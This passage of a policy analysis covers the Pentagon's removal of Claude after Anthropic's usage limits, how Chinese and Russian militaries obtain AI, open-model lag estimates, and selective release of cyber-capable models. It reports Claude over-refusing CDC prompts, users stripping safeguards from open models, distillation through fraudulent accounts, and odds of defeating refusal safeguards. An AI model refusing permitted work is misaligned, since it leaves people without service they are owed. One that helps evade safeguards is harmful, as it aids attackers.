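Neither case is clearly over. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its challenge, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. After Lin's decision in the other case, Axios expected the government to appeal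 (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

The September ruling makes it riskier for developers to refuse the government. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for turning down Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If refusing can get a supplier labeled a national-security risk, developers are less likely to refuse together, and the government is more likely to find a willing seller.

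### How long the replacement took

The ban formally took effect immediately, but the military kept using Claude. Palantir, a data company, had built the model into its Maven Smart System, which sorts intelligence and helps commanders find and rank targets. The United States was then using Maven in its campaign in Iran. McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cited Washington Post sources who said that Claude would stay until a replacement arrived. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-March that even starting the switch would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Marine Corps moved faster, with one of its colonels saying on 20 March that it would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine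 Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

Scientific American explained that such a switch is slow because engineers have to remove the model from each system separately, and its replacement must pass security reviews before it handles classified data. Each model also fails in different ways, so operators who have learned when to distrust Claude have to learn this again for its replacement.

In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September, and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into so many systems. It had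 stopped using Anthropic's products by 5 October, according to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of a BBC report.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on 11 October that the Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic's AI had had no operational impact. He named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as substitutes, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

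The switch therefore took about seven months, but the Pentagon had a model throughout. Anthropic went on supplying Claude, and the department fought a war with it while preparing the substitutes. A state whose supplier cut it off overnight would have fared worse, especially if it had only one model cleared for classified work, as the Pentagon did until early 2026. Michael now calls that dependence a mistake regardless of the dispute, since the one model might also have fallen behind its competitors. The Pentagon could move as fast as it did partly because it had signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2025, before it needed them.

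### What the switch cost

Sankar and Michael both have reasons to describe the change as painless. Sankar attributes Palantir's commercial growth to customers' ability to switch models, and Michael was defending a decision he had pushed for. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both.

An official who uses GenAI.mil told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription at home let them do in 20 minutes work that took four hours on government systems. The official blamed features the platform lacked, such as the ability to build agents or connect to an inbox, so the comparison reflects the platform more than the models on it.

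The dispute did keep Claude off GenAI.mil, where the department had planned to add it soon after the platform's launch in December 2025. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but it came on 31 August, together with Grok. Until then, Google's Gemini was the only leading commercial model on the platform. Some of the wait for a second one would probably have happened anyway, since ChatGPT and Grok were late too.

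The department's transition costs are harder to measure, because it declined to discuss the specifics with Scientific American. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business, Defense News reported. After the Pentagon's decision, though, Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile app downloads for the first time.

Most of the disruption to the Pentagon came from the ban rather than the use limits. Anthropic was willing to keep supplying Claude for everything except two purposes. The department could have kept it in Maven and bought those two capabilities elsewhere, without having to remove the model from every system. Supporters of the ban reply that a partial relationship would have left the department vulnerable. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that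 a critical supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. How much that uncertainty mattered depends on whether Claude was likely to fail when the military needed it.

### Whether the replacements kept the limits

OpenAI's terms are looser than Anthropic's because they require human control over weapons only where law or policy already does. In a memo that later leaked, Amodei told staff that the protections OpenAI had agreed with the Pentagon were "safety theater".

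Anthropic, however, had no means of enforcing its terms on Claude Gov because it could not see into the systems the model ran on, whereas OpenAI says it screens the Pentagon's use with its own classifiers. If that is accurate, the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with a supplier that has looser terms but some means of enforcing them. On paper, the fear that a vendor might interfere during an operation therefore applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic.

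Nemotron is even less restricted, because no supplier can monitor an army's use of open weights. Sankar says that people who build applications on Maven choose which model to use. In such a system, the strictest supplier's terms matter little, because a user who runs into one company's limit can pick another model. Only the law and the department's own rules apply to every model. Smaller companies were also eager to sell. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported that generals and combatant commanders had begun calling defence AI start-ups.

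### The surveillance refusal

A developer that refuses to help with mass surveillance of Americans barely weakens the United States against China or Russia, because neither country becomes stronger when the Pentagon lacks a profile of every American. In the loss formula, v is close to zero for this rivalry, however useful such profiles might be to an administration at home.

Anthropic's terms already allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, so the refusal would hurt the government only where an investigation of foreigners turned into bulk collection on Americans. Critics can object that searching everyone's data might find some of the foreign spies and saboteurs who live among ordinary residents. Anthropic also had a practical concern that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

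The Pentagon's conduct suggests that it put little value on the use Anthropic had forbidden. Three days after banning Anthropic, it added a prohibition on deliberate surveillance of Americans to OpenAI's contract. This wording is weaker, since "deliberate" leaves room for incidental collection, but a department that thought the capability vital would probably not have accepted any such clause from the replacement. The dispute seems to have been more about who writes the rule than about the capability itself.

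The claim that limits disadvantage law-abiding states therefore does not hold for this refusal. The limit could only have disadvantaged an American government that wanted to watch its own citizens, and a competitor without such a clause could remove that disadvantage.

### The autonomous-weapons refusal

The critics' argument is stronger for fully autonomous weapons, because they could matter in a war against a rival. If Claude was as unreliable as Anthropic said, the department lost little in 2026. A later loss is harder to rule out, because Anthropic did not promise a date or a test that would end the ban. That makes Michael's worry about depending on the company reasonable.

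The forbidden use was also a small part of what AI did for the military. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming ten eight-hour workdays, that cuts the work from 4,000 hours to four. Anthropic's limits allowed this kind of planning as long as people made the decisions, and Sankar insists that AI does not pick the targets.

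Those figures also mean that person spends about 14 seconds on each strike. A ban on full autonomy does nothing to lengthen so brief a human check. By Sankar's numbers, the limit denied the Pentagon a modest further gain in speed, while the larger gain was available to it all along. A rival that removed the person would save four hours a day, which might matter a lot in a drone battle but hardly at all in planning an air campaign.

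Anthropic's refusal does not affect the smaller programs makers can put on board drones that have to fly without a radio link. It matters mainly where a model on a server would direct weapons that stay connected, and there the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI.

### Could a limited model fail in mid-operation?

The government's best reply is that a supplier's restrictions could make a model stop working during some other, lawful operation. This argument does not depend on whether the government needs autonomous weapons. The appeals majority accepted it, citing the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". This might happen in several ways, and the evidence differs for each.

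A remote shutdown is the least plausible way for a developer's refusal to leave its government without a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed Claude model. Michael also warned in the memorandum of "drift", a gradual decline as Anthropic fed in new data, but a deployed model does not change until someone replaces it.

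The majority answered that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". It will want new versions, and Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one in training, so a future Claude might refuse more than the last. The department does test each version before approving it, and the record contained no explanation of why testing would miss such a change. Government lawyers told Lin in July that the models are too enormous and opaque to evaluate like hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*.

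Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Katsas called the model unpredictable and Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Those descriptions are fair, but they fit every supplier's models, so replacing Claude with ChatGPT or Grok does not remove the risk of unpredictable behavior. The Pentagon now has several models ready at once, which reduces that risk.

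Models sometimes refuse legitimate government work. In 2025, Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. But the two disputed limits existed only in the contract, so deleting them would not have made Claude less likely to refuse.

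The more serious danger is that an officer might obey the contract and delay an operation. Michael says that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Even without such a call, a careful commander who was unsure whether an operation counted as autonomous warfare might stop to ask a lawyer, while a careless one would carry on. The critics are right that, in this case, a limit most hinders those who take it seriously. Clearer wording would reduce the problem, and the two sides were still exchanging wording when Hegseth's deadline passed.

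An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic put on the record, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the questioning raised doubts at the department about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection. Lin noted that Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use. Claude did not fail in the operation, though the episode may be a reason to distrust the company's future intentions.

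### Google in 2018 and Microsoft in 2025

Google had earlier refused to continue its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. In spring 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter demanding that the company stop, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year, and it then published principles that ruled out work on weapons.

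Maven continued without Google. Palantir took over much of the work, and by 2025 the army had raised the ceiling of Palantir's Maven Smart System contract to about $1.3 billion. As with Anthropic, Google left gradually and its successor had time to prepare. Because Google gave notice, it is hard to tell whether its refusal slowed Maven at all.

The refusal did not last, either. Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles in February 2025, and that December its Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil. While the ban stood, critics made the same complaint that Pentagon officials make now. General Joseph Dunford, then the country's highest-ranking officer, told senators in 2019 that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. He objected that Google had refused its own government while continuing research in a rival's territory. A better access limit would have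 answered that objection without any change to the company's weapons policy.

Microsoft's case concerned a foreign government and a more ordinary service, cloud storage. In August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. After a review, the company announced on 25 September that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

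By then the unit had apparently moved the recordings. The Guardian reported that it did so within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. An Israeli security official said that Microsoft's decision did not damage the army's capabilities. The refusal stopped Microsoft from hosting the work, but it came too late to deny the unit anything it had already stored.

The speed of replacement depended on which service each supplier refused to provide. Several companies sell cloud storage on much the same terms, so a customer can move its files in days. A language model inside a classified targeting system took months to replace, because security staff had to approve the new one and operators had to learn how it behaved. A more specialised service with fewer sellers would take even longer to replace.

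Governments can also prepare for refusals. Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government under a 2021 contract called Nimbus, and the Guardian reported in October 2025 that the contract forbids the companies to suspend services even if the customer breaks their usage policies. Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause has a similar purpose. A state that secures such terms from several suppliers before a dispute starts will lose much less when one of them refuses.

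## How do militaries outside the limits get capable AI?

The Chinese and Russian armed forces have no contracts with Anthropic or OpenAI, so stricter contract terms don't reduce their access to AI. They buy AI from domestic developers, download open-weight models, or use restricted models without permission, sometimes to train a rival model on the outputs. How much developer limits restrict them depends on how good these alternatives are and how soon they become available.

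### Buying from Chinese developers

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), advertises many of its purchases online. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. According to CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, 1,560 organisations won contracts. China's established defence companies led, but newer suppliers and research institutes were also important. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* reports that PLA units' requests in the same two years included software to merge sensor data and help commanders choose targets.

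In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement notices from a six-month period in 2025 for tools built on the open-weight models of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Private firms won most of these contracts, perhaps because they adapt faster than state-owned ones. In an investigation reprinted by the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters reported seeing a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Qwen, the model family of China's Alibaba. Reuters could not verify every notice that Cheung and Lau had used.

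McFaul and Bresnick describe some of the Chinese military's requests for DeepSeek in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province wanted a training system for cyber operations that worked with DeepSeek and offered "intelligent attack". In August, another unit wanted DeepSeek to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. In other notices, the military sought DeepSeek for propaganda tools and a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

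A tender shows what a unit wants, but it doesn't show whether the unit received it or whether it worked. The PLA's website carries about 25,000 notices a day, so a few dozen in six months is a tiny share, although the most secret purchases presumably never appear there. McFaul and Bresnick, who favour tighter controls on chip exports, acknowledge that public notices cannot support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. The evidence does show that Chinese units want commercial language models and that Chinese companies will supply them.

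The PLA has a willing supplier in DeepSeek, but some of its own experts have doubts about the product. Cheung and Lau cite specialists at an artillery academy who judged R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles. They considered V3 more suitable, but found that it reasoned less deeply and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. The full versions of R1 and V3 are the same size, so the specialists may have meant a cut-down version. Defence institutes also reported fluctuating delays and results that were hard to reproduce on a strained network.

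### Downloading a model and ignoring its licence

Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could not enforce it. A few days after the report, Meta gave American agencies and defence contractors permission to use Llama.

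Until then, the licence had held back American contractors who followed it but had not stopped the PLA. Few cases fit the critics' claim better. The harm was probably small, since American agencies could buy stronger models from other companies, and Meta ended the restriction by changing a few lines of its policy.

PLA units now need American models less. Most Chinese labs publish their models' weights and charge far less than foreign competitors for their best products, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen. Some Chinese models are also built on American ones. McFaul and Bresnick report that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 export-controlled Nvidia chips to run "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model in research on infrared and electromagnetic signatures. "DeepSeek-70B"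 probably refers to a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its own R1 model.

Russia can download the same files. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that used a Qwen model to write its commands, and linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. This is firmer evidence than a tender because investigators found the program in use, but it concerns hackers, not front-line troops. Public evidence that Russian combat units rely on language models is much thinner than the Chinese record.

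Chinese developers also set limits. Moonshot deliberately limited the ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). Users can remove a model's refusals more easily than they can restore a missing ability. The Beijing company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but that users who run it on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

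### How far behind the open models are

A military that cannot buy the leading American models can still use the best open-weight model, so the lag between the two is roughly the most an access limit can set it back. Several groups have measured this lag using different methods and got different results.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far open models lag behind closed ones on a single index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The lag is the number of days between the first time a closed model on sale scored as high as the open model and the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in December 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. The lag then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

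Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score and uses it to measure how far open models lagged behind the leading model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. To allow for noise, it recalculates the scores many times from resampled data and counts an open model as level with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. This test is generous to open models. It gives an average lag of four months, which rises to six if the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the older leader's.

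CAISI (2026) jointly estimated the abilities of 35 models and the difficulties of tasks from the models' results on 16 benchmarks. It modeled the chance that model i solves task j as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, with American models from earlier months.

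Two other analyses use different data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) starts from the evaluator METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has an interest in finding a small gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, separates nine public benchmarks from eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

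| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open model on each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, 6 under the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
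| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro is about two months behind by DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, put it eight months behind. In CAISI's comparison, V4 Pro scored 97% on a public mathematics contest and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Epoch AI suggests that open developers tune their models harder for public tests.

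A military's tasks are more like the private tests because the developer has not seen them, so the longer estimates are probably a better guide to what the PLA would notice in practice. However, the newest open models may have narrowed the gap. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, judged in July 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had reduced it from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

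An overall figure can also hide a wide gap in a particular skill. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test of hacking ability that CAISI (2026) published in July, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber skills in general. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

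Raschka and Epoch AI both note that leading companies may have stronger models that they have not released, so the true lead may be longer. Access limits do not account for that part of the lead, since nobody could have bought those models.

A lag of a few months may also matter less because armies install software slowly. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, and PLA units were still asking contractors to build systems around DeepSeek in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. A military that takes a year to field a model may lose more time to its own procurement than to a four-month lag.

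### Using restricted models without permission

Some users reach restricted models despite access limits. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported closing accounts belonging to hacking groups tied to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Russian group, APT28, had used OpenAI's models to research satellite communications and radar. OpenAI judged that its models had given such groups only limited help.

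Distillation, or copying a model through its outputs, happens on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. The Chinese government rejected American accusations of distillation in a press release that CSET translated.

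If Anthropic's count is right, its access limit did not stop its main Chinese competitors from using Claude. The count is weaker evidence of how much they gained, because it doesn't separate ordinary use from collecting training data or show how much worse their models would have been without Claude.

Estimates of training computing power offer a rough check on how much distillation helped DeepSeek. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with 9.7 × 10²⁴ computing operations, against 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, a figure it marks as speculative. By these estimates, DeepSeek needed about a seventh of the computing power. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, which implies a factor of 2 to 15 over eight months.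 Ordinary progress could therefore explain the whole difference, though distillation may well have contributed. Rules against copying might lengthen the lag by less than the size of the alleged campaign suggests.

The PLA benefits when Chinese labs distill American models, even if no soldier has a Claude account. McFaul and Bresnick point out that China's commercial labs, not its government, develop the country's best models, and that the PLA then buys or downloads them.

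### Drones run on small vision models

Much of the autonomy on today's battlefields does not come from language models. A drone that recognises tanks on video uses a vision model, a much smaller program trained to spot certain kinds of object. The smallest open vision models in common use have about 3 million parameters. The language model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, nearly a million times as many, and needs powerful servers. A small vision model runs on a palm-sized computer, and no company can monitor it or switch it off in flight.

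Radio jamming has made drone guidance software valuable in Ukraine. A pilot usually picks the target through the drone's camera, and the software then follows the target and steers the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the connection. In a March 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. That improvement may be optimistic, since conditions vary widely along the front, but both sides have acted as if the gain were real. Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets so that cheap chips can run them. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion said it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

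Russia builds similar systems with parts from the open market. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that carried an Nvidia computer on a Chinese-made circuit board and could search for and select targets on its own. The account comes from Russia's enemy but is based on captured wreckage. It suggests that a state doesn't need a leading language model to build a weapon that chooses its own targets, although it is unclear how well the V2U chooses them.

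Joseph Redmon, who created a popular family of open vision models called YOLO, said in February 2020 that he had stopped doing computer vision research, partly because of its military uses. Two months later, other researchers released a new version, so someone else took the work, as in Glover's case of the scientist and the weapons job. Redmon's earlier models also remained available to everyone.

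Chatbot policies affect drone autonomy mostly through the engineers who use language models to write software. A Ukrainian start-up on Anthropic's standard terms isn't allowed to ask Claude for targeting code, while a Russian engineer can ask GLM-5.2. This puts the law-abiding side at a disadvantage, as critics say. But the start-up can also download GLM-5.2, so it loses only the difference in capability between the two models. On PortBench, the closest of CAISI's tests to this kind of work, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61%. That is a noticeable handicap for a small team in a hurry, unless a supplier with looser terms helps it.

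Large models may eventually be used closer to the weapon. The PLA has requested a DeepSeek command system for unmanned vehicles, in which a language model would coordinate a group of vehicles, probably from a ground station. CSET suggested in an earlier study that the PLA might place AI on board its vehicles because its leaders consider its communication networks vulnerable. A developer's ban could matter at the ground station, but the PLA already has a domestic model for that job.

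### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

In a policy paper on competition with China published on 14 May 2026, Anthropic argued that democracies hold a commanding lead in computing power. It cited an analysis that puts Huawei's total AI computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese labs stay close anyway because they smuggle chips, rent American computing power in foreign data centres and distil American models.

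The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States closes these loopholes, passes laws against distillation and exports its own AI infrastructure, and ends up 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese labs nearly catch up and the Chinese government expands AI surveillance and repression. Anthropic also warns that a close race would weaken safety standards, and says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs have published safety evaluations.

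Anthropic has a commercial stake in this argument. Luong finds that Chinese labs charge far less for their best products, which explains why a leading American company would welcome laws that hold them back. The Decoder notes that the paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls. But Anthropic has also given up revenue to keep Chinese-controlled firms out, so the argument isn't only a sales pitch, and the company's commercial interest doesn't make its facts wrong.

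Critics dispute parts of this argument. The Chinese government denies the distillation. Luong attributes much of China's progress to openness, because widely used models get improved, which attracts more users. Closing loopholes would not stop that process. CSET researchers warned in *Foreign Affairs* that technological advantages may be hard-won but short-lived, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Andrew Lohn, also at CSET, argued in September 2026 that winning the AI race does not guarantee a military benefit unless a state has a plan to turn better models into victories.

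The forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead is the hardest part to assess. It is well above every current estimate of the lag, and it depends on export controls and new laws as well as on developers. A lead that long would make use limits less of a disadvantage, because a state two years ahead can more safely refuse an unreliable weapon for a while than a state three months ahead. Anthropic's access limits and use limits therefore support each other, but only if the access limits hold.

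### How much delay each limit buys

A use limit in a government contract does not delay military AI in China or Russia, which never signed such a contract. Any benefit must come from the limit's effect on the compliant state or on later agreements.

A use limit in the licence of an open-weight model doesn't delay militaries outside the limits either. It can put law-abiding states at a disadvantage if honest contractors obey it, as with Llama before November 2024. Developers may cause a longer delay by leaving certain abilities out of a published model, but only until others train those abilities back in.

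An access limit on a closed model can delay a rival by at most about as long as open models lag behind closed ones. On the measures above, that is roughly three to eight months for general ability, and perhaps ten on tasks unlike the public tests. If a new capability stays useful for two years, a rival that gets it three months late still has it for 88% of that time, and one that gets it eight months late has it for 67%. The rival is then behind again on the next capability. Based on Mozilla's figures, closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can at any given time.

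The real delay is probably shorter than the lag. The PLA probably wouldn't run its war plans on an American company's servers even if Anthropic allowed it, because Beijing is pushing its own institutions towards domestic technology. Unauthorised accounts also reduce the delay for Chinese labs. The access limit might still lengthen the lag by slowing distillation, but nobody has measured by how much.

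Most of the delay before militaries outside the limits get capable AI comes from the developer's decision to keep the weights private, so it would remain even if the company dropped its ban on autonomous weapons. Publishing the weights would nearly eliminate the delay, even with the ban in place.

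## Who holds a dangerous capability when a model goes only to selected users?

A developer can limit access by user instead of by country. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each tried releasing a model, or some of its abilities, only to users they had chosen or vetted, mainly because they worried about hacking. The chosen users get a head start in repairing software flaws. That head start lasts until another developer offers the same ability with fewer conditions. Whether outsiders end up safer depends on how long that takes and on what the chosen users do in the meantime.

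### Whom Anthropic let in

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it generally. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic instead gave access through a programme for securing important software. According to its *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could also use the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security groups. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that the company invited about 150 more organisations in June, which brought the total to about 200.

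The launch partners were all American. The British government got access through its AI Security Institute (AISI), which received the model early to judge whether it really was a step change, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. But testing a model is different from using it to defend government systems, and on 12 June the government was still exploring how to use such models safely in its own cyber defence, according to *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a post by the technology ministry (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

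Allies without such an arrangement had good reason to object, since they depended on foreign companies to find flaws in software they also used. They could also lose access to a model sold to the public, as happened when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals.

### Vetting the user instead of withholding the model

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber sorts customers by identity and by how much the company trusts them. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as more useful to verified defenders, and it continues to restrict dangerous requests. Some of these defenders use a variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Trusted access is therefore a use limit that OpenAI relaxes for customers it trusts.

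By the autumn Anthropic had moved to a similar arrangement. Its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Fable, on public sale since 1 September, refuses high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests or hands them to a weaker model, while Mythos answers more of them for vetted defenders and researchers. Anyone with a subscription can therefore use the model that has the dangerous capability, and only the safeguards block that capability.

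OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, on 3 September, and promised it to all paying ChatGPT users within days. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky.

A refusal rate of 91.5% leaves an 8.5% chance that any one attempt succeeds. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 59%. An attacker's real odds are lower, because OpenAI monitors accounts across conversations and a long attack needs the model to comply many times. The safeguards make misuse slower and riskier for the attacker but do not rule it out.

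### The argument over a head start

Anthropic argues that selective release lets defenders repair flaws before attackers find them. The company says Mythos Preview has already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Much of the benefit could reach people outside the programme. If Microsoft or a volunteer maintainer repairs a widely used program, a hospital in Portugal becomes safer when it installs the update, even though it never had access to Claude.

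The hospital gains nothing if the flaw is in software that no partner maintains, such as a records system built for a single region. A published repair may even leave it worse off for a while, because the repair shows attackers where the flaw was and many organisations install updates slowly. Outsiders face this risk without access to the model. Selective release also has commercial effects. Two launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and their smaller competitors had to work without the model.

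Some observers suspected that Anthropic's caution about Mythos Preview was a sales technique. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the launch to OpenAI's in 2019, when the company talked up the dangers of its text generator GPT-2 while withholding it. Society adjusted to GPT-2 and its successors without the flood of disinformation OpenAI had feared, though the article says Anthropic's caution may be justified. Independent tests by AISI support that caution more than GPT-2's history does, because Mythos Preview did something no earlier model had managed.

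### How long the head start lasted

AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step intrusion into a small company, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The range had no active defenders, and the model started with access to the network, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems.

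On the shorter, easier tasks, Mythos Preview scored about the same as models already on sale, according to UC Today. Its advantage was in carrying out a long series of steps, which a real intrusion requires.

Other models soon did the same.

| When in 2026 | Model | Result on The Last Ones | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Never finished, 16 steps on average | The public, with safeguards |
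| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Finished 3 of 10 attempts, 22 steps on average | Selected organisations |
| Weeks later | GPT-5.5 | Finished 2 of 10 attempts | The public, with safeguards |
| July | Kimi K3 | Finished at least once, 17 steps on average | Anyone, once Moonshot published the weights |

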